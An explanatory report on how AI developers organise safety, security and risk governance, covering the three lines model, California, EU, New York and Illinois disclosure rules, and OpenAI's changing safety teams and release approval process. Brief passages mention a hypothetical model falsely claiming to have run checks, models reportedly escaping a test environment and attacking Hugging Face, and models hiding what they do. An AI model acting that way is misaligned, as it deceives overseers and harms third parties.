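# How chipmakers and AI developers organise their internal AI safety and security teams

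## What safety and security teams do, and how outsiders learn about them

AI safety and security staff work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and to keep attackers out of those systems and the companies that own them. Developers of large AI models employ such staff, as do makers of the chips that train and run the models, though much of the chipmakers' work belongs to older engineering fields. The best-known developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. These firms use many of the same terms but differ in who does the work, whom those people report to and what they can stop. Outsiders can see only part of these arrangements.

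### The kinds of work

An alignment team studies and trains models so that they behave as their developers intend. Its researchers might build a programming task on which a model could cheat, count how often it does, and change the training until it cheats less. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, which even a well-behaved model may be able to do. Testers might ask the model to solve problems from laboratory work with viruses or to break into a simulated company network.

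Safeguards teams build and run the filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit misuse once a model has users. For example, they write software that blocks answers about nerve agents and close the accounts of people who keep asking. Red teams are staff or contractors who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The target may be the model, the filters or the company's own network, so outsiders can learn little from "red team" in a job title unless they know what the team attacks.

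Security work also comes in two kinds that are easily confused. Information security protects the company's own systems, staff and model weights against theft and intrusion. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Product security means finding and fixing vulnerabilities in what the company sells, which for a chipmaker includes chips, the driver software that operates them, and other programs. Functional safety, which predates both current AI models and concerns about them, is the engineering discipline of preventing harm when hardware or software fails. It is used in cars and industry. For example, a car's braking computer must still respond safely when a memory cell flips.

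Risk governance means deciding which risks the company will accept, who judges the evidence and who can give approval. AI developers usually set out their approach in a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

### Three weeks before a release

Suppose an invented developer, Calder, plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its evaluation team, eight people under the head of research, tests a near-final version. The model does about as well as its predecessor on most tests but much better on a set of virology troubleshooting problems, and the evaluators cannot rule out that it would help a novice. A red team of staff and hired biologists tries 300 times to get the same help past the filters and succeeds 11 times. The safeguards team retrains the filters. Information security shortens the list of people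 who can copy the weights. The alignment team reports that the model sometimes claims to have run checks that it skipped.

With two weeks left, Calder's chief risk officer judges the evidence with a small staff, none of whom did any of the testing. The officer sends the virology test back for a rerun with more attempts per question, reads through the 11 successes, and recommends release provided that the new filter stays on and customers may not retrain the model. The head of product, who has promised a customer a date, objects to the retraining ban. The chief executive reads both opinions and signs off on the release.

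Three months later, Calder's internal auditors review the file. They check that the rerun took place and that nobody altered the recommendation as it went up the management chain. They also check that Calder released the same version it had tested, since it kept training the model until the last week. Their report goes to a committee of the board without passing through the chief executive.

Release authority is the power to approve, delay or refuse the release or internal use of a model. At Calder, only the chief executive has it. A mandate is the work a team has to do and the decisions it may take or block. The risk officer's mandate includes ordering a rerun and writing a recommendation, but not refusing a model's release or internal use. The evaluators may only test and report.

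A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, up to the executive who sets its budget and priorities. The evaluators' line runs through the head of research, whose own success depends on the model coming out. Calder could move all eight of them under the risk officer tomorrow without changing a single test, and an outsider who knew only the tests would notice nothing. (Whether such a move makes a company safer is a matter of dispute.)

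### The three lines model

Banks and many other firms use a standard scheme for arrangements like Calder's called the three lines model, which divides risk work between those who build, those who oversee risk, and auditors independent of both. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out how the model might fit an AI company. The first line is the managers who run research and products and own the resulting risks, up to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. The second line is the risk managers and the legal and compliance staff, who both help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board because part-time directors otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. Schuett also has the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

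So Calder's evaluators and head of research sit in the first line, its risk officer in the second and its auditors in the third. Safety researchers are harder to place. Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and thought that companies should arguably avoid giving them the second line's job.

The boundary has not become clearer since. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body behind the Three Lines Model, replaced its paper on the subject in July 2026. Its page *Statements of Position* describes the new version as adaptable to organisations of different structure and maturity. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, second-line specialists still monitor and challenge, and need enough separation from the first line to spot patterns.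 But GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* relays the criticism that the new definition leaves the place of information security unclear, since information security departments both operate controls and give advice. This is a practical difficulty for an AI developer, because the people who operate the controls protecting its model weights are often the same people who tell management whether those controls are good enough.

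Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said that their organisation followed the model, but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The existing evidence concerns only internal audit, and some of it measures perceived rather than actual changes in risk. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics also say that second-line staff are too close to the people chasing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the first line shows them. The last criticism applies to Calder's risk officer, who knows about the 11 successful attacks because the red team wrote them down.

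In 2022 the big technology companies had internal audit departments, though Schuett saw no sign that they had adopted the full model, and smaller AI laboratories usually had no internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things auditors could examine, which are the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and governance (release gates, escalation, the power to override a decision). They rate governance audits as the cheapest and the least disruptive to releases. They also found little evidence that anyone currently provides that kind of assurance at AI developers, so Calder's auditors would be unusual. Outside checks concentrate on particular model abilities and on security certificates.

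### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. A chipmaker is therefore covered only if it trains such a model itself.

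The central provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. Two of them directly concern who makes decisions. The developer must describe its approach to "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The section does not require the developer to name a responsible officer, set out a reporting line or say how many staff it has. Calder could comply by writing a paragraph about its risk committee, without disclosing that its risk officer cannot block a release.

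The paragraph would still bind Calder. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, and it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information removed and keeps the full text for five years. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. No outside auditor checks compliance. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

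European rules cover developers' internal organisation in much more detail. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means, but the underlying obligations have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, distinguishes four responsibilities for "systemic" risk, roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. These responsibilities match the three lines plus the board, as Calder's case shows.

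| Responsibility under the Code | Who should hold it | At Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The committee that receives the audit |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | Chief risk officer |
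| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, who informs the board | Internal auditors |

A signatory that follows this pattern, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. Smaller firms may have simpler arrangements. Signatories also promise the people in these roles adequate staff, money, information and computing power, which is more than any of the American texts contain. Commitment 8 does not specify whether the monitoring executive can refuse a release. Calder would already fit the pattern.

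The public sees less of this than the regulator does. A signatory's framework must describe how the signatory has allocated the four responsibilities, and the signatory must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, of the framework. But it has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The more exact European description may therefore remain unpublished, while the document that California requires developers to publish need include few details about responsibility.

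OpenAI wrote one document for both regimes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In its section on responsibility, which is about half a page long, OpenAI names two of its legal entities, gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of the Irish one, and refers readers to an appendix of another document for its deployment decisions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment left outsiders worse off in one respect, because it dropped the original act's requirement that developers designate senior compliance personnel. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a published framework modelled on California's replaced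 that requirement. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's phrase about internal governance practices almost word for word, but requires developers to describe them "in detail".

New York also imposes some new duties. Large developers must file a statement that lists their main owners and three contact people for official inquiries, and renew it every two years. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These requirements do not reveal who has the authority to release a model, and the contact people do not need to have any say over safety. However, the act also empowers a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules and consider further publication requirements, so developers could later have to disclose more.

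Illinois has gone further than both states. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act mirrors the California and New York laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California dropped that requirement. An auditor with access could find out whether Calder's rerun ever happened, which readers can't learn from Calder's website.

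### What each source can show

A company's published framework is the best evidence of what it has promised, and since SB 53 those promises have had some legal force. It is weak evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They warn that they may have underrated companies that do good work but write little about it, and overrated companies that write well but do not follow through. As an example of the latter, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests) after committing to share evaluation results.

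Their results on governance still show how little the documents disclose. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks relied on phrases like "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. These scores date from 2025, and some are based on versions that the companies have since replaced. Anyone citing a framework needs to give its version, especially since companies do not always announce their edits. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in these texts.

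Job postings give details that frameworks skip, such as reporting lines, intended mandates and pay. For example, Calder might advertise for a lead evaluator who will report to the head of research, design biology tests and earn between $300,000 and $400,000. But the post may stay empty for a year, or Calder may fill it from inside and rewrite the job. The number of advertisements is also a poor guide to the size of a team, because the same vacancy can appear in three cities and a company with no advertisements may have finished hiring.

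Managers write internal memos for staff who will notice mistakes, so a leaked memo that moves the evaluators from research to product is good evidence that the chief executive ordered the move that day. It is poor evidence of which division the evaluators belong to six months later. Outsiders see only the memos that somebody chose to leak, so they may never see one that reversed the order.

People who leave can disclose what no document contains, such as that the risk officer objected in the last week and the release went ahead. They know their own part of the work well, but an evaluator who resigns over the virology result may not know what the board heard about it, and is also in dispute with the company. Confidentiality agreements and fear of reprisal also affect who speaks and how much they tell. The law has begun to help. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that SB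 53 includes protection for whistleblowers, and the EU Code lists the absence of retaliation among its signs of a healthy risk culture. The Code's chairs nevertheless thought European protection inadequate and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel.

Regulators will hold more evidence, most of which the public will not be able to see. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. New York will require much the same, and exempts these summaries and all incident reports from its public-records law; outsiders will get an anonymised annual digest from 2028. Outsiders currently know least about internal use, because a model that only employees can use needs no launch and may have no model card. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues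 (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of such models. At Calder, the governance section would have to cover who let staff start using the new model weeks before the chief executive signed anything.

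## OpenAI: from separate safety teams to safety inside research

Since 2023, OpenAI has had at least five teams working on safety or readiness. It dissolved three of them, and it denies a newspaper report that it dissolved a fourth. The fifth, Safety Systems, has reported since July 2026 to a vice president who also oversees research. Calder's evaluators worked under the head of research from the start, whereas OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in steps over three years. OpenAI's leaders gave much the same reason for the changes in 2026 as in 2024.

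| Team | Began | Leaders | Mandate | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | 2023 | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke (2024), then Saachi Jain (July 2026) | Safe deployment of models | Under the vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Control of AI more capable than people | Dissolved May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Assessment of catastrophic risks | In dispute since August 2026 |
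| AGI Readiness | In place by October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advice on preparing the company and society for AGI | Dissolved October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | 25 September 2024 | Joshua Achiam | Promotion of the company's mission | Dissolved by February 2026 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that could do most economically valuable work.

### Three teams in place of one division

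Dave Willner led OpenAI's trust and safety division until he stepped down in July 2023. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a copy of a brief from The Verge, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on safety assessments of the foundation models beneath OpenAI's products. These were roughly a safeguards team, an alignment team and a dangerous-capability evaluation team, each with its own leader.

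Safety Systems later grew well beyond safeguards. OpenAI's job posting *Program Manager, Safety* lists evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions among the team's work. Other postings describe smaller groups within the team. *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a group that tries to make models safer during the first and longest phase of training, and to detect unsafe behaviour while that phase is still running. *Researcher, Safety Oversight* describes a group that studies how people can keep oversight of models as the models improve. This is alignment research, so the division of 2023 had blurred well before the teams were formally merged.

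### Superalignment and the promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it made an unusual public commitment to give the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used in AI research. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never got close to the promised 20%. The company set compute budgets each quarter, and Superalignment received an ordinary allocation far below what it had been promised. Researchers could also request "flex" compute between the quarterly meetings, but management routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about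 the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Despite the company's public promise, the team therefore had to apply to research and technology executives for compute, its main resource, on the same terms as everyone else.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker finding that the team got around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If the New Yorker measured against the same base, the team received a tenth or less of its due on the first reading, and between a fifth and two fifths on the second. On the third, OpenAI was on schedule when it dissolved the team, with more than three years still to run. That reading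 is hard to square with how OpenAI advertised the promise, but a percentage does little to bind a company that hasn't said what it is a percentage of, or by when.

The evidence that the team was short of compute is fairly good. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs or their equity, but Leike wrote publicly on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back, but another said that the team had been short of compute from the outset. If so, the boardroom dispute can't fully explain the shortage, though it did lead to the loss of the one leader with enough standing to argue for the team's budget. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work.

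Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of them carried on with similar projects elsewhere in the company. But by his count, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, a wider group than Superalignment, and only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so his count must rest partly on what other people reported, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of current products. It is still one of the few published figures for this part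 of the company.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about how to control future ones. The reply was also an argument for keeping safety researchers close to the people building the models.

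### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next team OpenAI disbanded was Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Brundage announced the decision in October 2024, when he resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the team's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the rest to other teams that Brundage did not name.

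Brundage's reasons were mostly about speech. OpenAI had increasingly restricted what its researchers could publish, and Brundage thought outsiders dismiss industry warnings as hype. Kokotajlo had separately described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and a growing say for communications and lobbying staff over publication. The two accounts support each other, but neither is evidence that OpenAI closed the team to silence it. Meyer suggests a more ordinary cause. Brundage's job had been shrinking for years as the company hired senior policy people above and around it, as often happens to early employees at growing technology firms. OpenAI offered to fund Brundage's later work and give it early access to models, but Brundage hesitated to accept because this might compromise the work's independence.

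Mission Alignment lasted longer. Altman announced the team, with Achiam in charge, on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. It was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam left five months later.

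The closure of Superalignment was a much larger change than the other two closures. Superalignment did technical research with its own (inadequate) supply of processors, while Mission Alignment was a seven-person team assigned to keep the company's purpose in view. Press accounts often wrongly present these teams as successors to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), for example, calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Counting both as "safety teams disbanded" is correct but gives little indication of how much testing or research OpenAI lost.

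### Preparedness and its three heads

The Preparedness team's work was the most directly relevant to releases, because its staff measured whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The newsletter Obsolete dates the team to December 2023, when OpenAI introduced its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

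Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the team's first head. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. The Information reported the move, and days after it happened several US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but the employee was in a position to compare the leaders. Candela replaced Mądry, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day.

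A May 2024 Verge story, copied by techyes, lists the people then in charge: Mądry for preparedness, Weng for safety, John Schulman for alignment science and Matt Knight for security. By the end of November, Schulman had gone to Anthropic, Weng had left, Mądry had moved to the reasoning job, and only Knight was still in his post.

Candela stayed in the role for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a healthcare applications team so that he could write code again after years of management. OpenAI had not announced this change either. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson said that the company had restructured. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of leaders who recommend safeguards, now handled governance. Several teams shared the preparedness work, including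 teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

In spring 2025, by OpenAI's own account, Preparedness had no head and its work was spread across the company. A former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

The company evidently wanted one person in charge again. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. In February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post, which had been vacant for about ten months.

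### The merger of July 2026

Five months after Scandinaro arrived as the new head, OpenAI reorganised the management above that role. Zeff reported in Wired in July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate the safety and research teams. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. TNW reported that the job covered model alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and the preparedness evaluations.

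Chief research officer Mark Chen announced in a memo to staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. She took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent head.

The reporting line had already changed once that year. Altman told staff in March 2026 that he had stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, according to a report by The Information relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sam Altman told staff he has ceded oversight of OpenAI's safety*. The teams no longer reported directly to the one executive responsible for the whole company. Chen announced the July change, so Safety Systems was probably inside the research organisation by then.

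Consider a biologist who tests models for help with viruses. At the start of 2026 the line above that person ran through the head of preparedness, where there was one, to Heidecke and then to Altman. The alignment researchers had a separate line, through Glaese. From July the biologist's line ran through Jain to Glaese, where it met the alignment researchers' line, and from Glaese to Chen. (The last step comes from a commentary, aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.)

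In practice, the merger changes who settles some disagreements. Suppose the biologist wants two more weeks of testing and the researchers training the model want to move on. When Heidecke and Glaese ran separate organisations, neither could overrule the other, so a serious dispute had to go to someone above both. Now Glaese can settle some of these disputes alone, which is faster and means that fewer of them reach anyone above her. A launch still has to go through OpenAI's formal approval process.

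Chen's stated reason for the merger was that OpenAI was training models much more often and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which had left the company with bigger problems of coordination around safety than ever before. In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety work needed to be integrated with model development and to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". A separate team can wait to test a finished model when releases are months apart, but when they are weeks apart, testers have to be there during training or they will always be late. Misaligned behaviour is also easier to correct during training than afterwards. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6, which it released the week Wired reported the merger, showed worrying forms of such behaviour compared with earlier models.

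Chen's argument supports giving safety staff early access to the models and a place in the discussion, but it doesn't establish that they need the same boss as the researchers. The Pretraining Safety group was already assigned to run evaluations during training when it belonged to Safety Systems. According to TNW, critics respond that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. The merger also fits poorly with the European code, which separates risk monitoring from research and products. A company following that pattern could not give the monitoring role to a vice president of research and safety.

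The merger may not have gone smoothly. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The report was damaging because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's account, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The company described the change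 as streamlining before its planned stock market listing. Brockman, quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, instead emphasised that better technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told at least two outlets, in the same words, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

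After OpenAI's denial, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said Engadget understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, "which is the only change to the team". TNW left its article unchanged and added a note above it describing the denial. It admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI had never before named the executive who oversees this work.

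OpenAI and the newspaper agree on most of the story, and both describe leaders for separate subjects. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain, and nothing in the newspaper's account, as TNW reports it, contradicts that. Scandinaro no longer runs preparedness and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. This closely matches the third subject in OpenAI's statement, so Scandinaro may well be one of the three leaders, though the statement named only Jain.

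The dispute is over whether these people still form a team. OpenAI can be right if a team is a group doing a certain kind of work under a shared name. The Financial Times has the better case if a team must have its own head, who sets its priorities and answers for all of its results, because OpenAI announced no successor to Scandinaro when it issued the denial. Jain is now the lowest-level manager in charge of all three subjects, and is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems.

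Someone has to consider the results from all the subjects together. A model might be slightly better at virology, much better at breaking into networks and somewhat better at hiding what it is doing, and the leader responsible for each subject could reasonably call that result tolerable. A head of preparedness would see all three results in the same week and have little else to work on. Jain will see them too, but has many other responsibilities. TNW similarly writes that no single team now has the whole picture. It also gives the opposing argument that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, and that specialists who work beside the engineers are more likely to bring about changes.

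OpenAI has run Preparedness without a head before, between spring 2025 and February 2026, when several teams shared its work. The work was then divided by function, with some teams measuring capabilities and others building mitigations. It is now divided by subject, which lets one person follow biological risk from the first test to the last filter. But OpenAI was dissatisfied enough with the earlier arrangement to hire a new head, and it has not publicly explained why it needs one less now that its models are stronger.

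### Who heads safety now

The best available evidence suggests that Jain is OpenAI's head of safety. The July memo made Jain interim head of Safety Systems, and in an August statement OpenAI said "our head of safety", without "interim". The company may have made the appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. According to Jain's home page, Jain previously led the safety training team, which trains OpenAI's released models to be safe and reliable, and did a doctorate at MIT supervised by Mądry, the first head of Preparedness. Jain's background is therefore in changing models, whereas Preparedness was set up to measure them. The August statement is weaker evidence of who holds the job in December than it would be at a company with less turnover, since none of the three heads of Preparedness stayed in that job for a full year.

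Several other people with knowledge of these arrangements have left. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. OpenAI would probably have lost some safety managers whatever its attitude to safety, because managers were leaving other parts of the company too. Fortune (2026) places Heidecke's exit in a run of departures that includes the heads of applications, enterprise sales and the Sora video app, and TNW cites a count of twelve executives gone in 2026 by August. One of Axios' sources regarded the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders.

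David Robinson, who led a group in Safety Systems that writes system cards (OpenAI's long model cards for major launches), resigned in October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises Robinson's argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems after release and then improving its guardrails. Robinson says this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds Robinson's complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The resignation followed reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak,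 though nobody has reported a connection.

Chen and Robinson both start from the pace of releases. Chen took it as given and moved the safety staff closer to the people setting it. Robinson thought the pace itself was the problem, and if so, changing who reports to whom will not solve it. Robinson's evidence deserves some weight because Robinson had written twelve launch reports and had seen what the tests found and how much time there was to act on it. But it is the account of one person who had decided to leave, and it concerns the culture of the whole company more than the merger.

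Robinson's departure also leaves OpenAI with less institutional knowledge of its Preparedness Framework. Robinson was the main drafter of the second version, according to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (程, 2026). Candela, who also worked closely on it, had moved to healthcare in 2025. OpenAI had named no successor to Robinson by 3 October.

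## OpenAI: who approves a model and who can stop a training run

The chief executive of OpenAI, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether the company releases a model. Staff first test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends what to do. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI sets out these powers in Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework, whose second and latest known version dates from April 2025. The appendix deals mainly with releases, but in 2026 the hardest decisions concerned models that OpenAI was still training and testing, and the company wrote new rules for them as it went.

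### From test results to a release

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

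Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is far better than the last one at troubleshooting virology experiments. Evaluators first run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. They then send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory trials run by outsiders.

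If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the harm could happen, what protects against each route, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or decide they are insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. For the virology model, it might propose giving the full version only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

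The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and provides the staff and money for safeguards. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch by delaying its recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends.

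The group's role is similar to that of the risk officer at Calder, the invented developer, who could send a test back and attach conditions but could not refuse a release. The main difference is that Calder's officer had done none of the testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of "internal safety leaders", some of whom may therefore be judging their own staff's work. Sandhini Agarwal, for example, who chaired the group in 2025, had led safety teams. Such leaders know where the tests are weak but also have reasons to judge them favourably.

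The Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (The Verge, 2024) that OpenAI was giving the committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Appendix B is less clear about this. It lets the board reverse a decision "where necessary", but does not require the committee or the board to approve a release in advance. Reversing a decision after launch is less effective than reversing it before, because the company can cut off access to a model but can't undo what people have already done with it.

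OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Leadership makes all final decisions under the appendix, so it would presumably make this one too, at a time when it had a strong commercial reason to approve the change.

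### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

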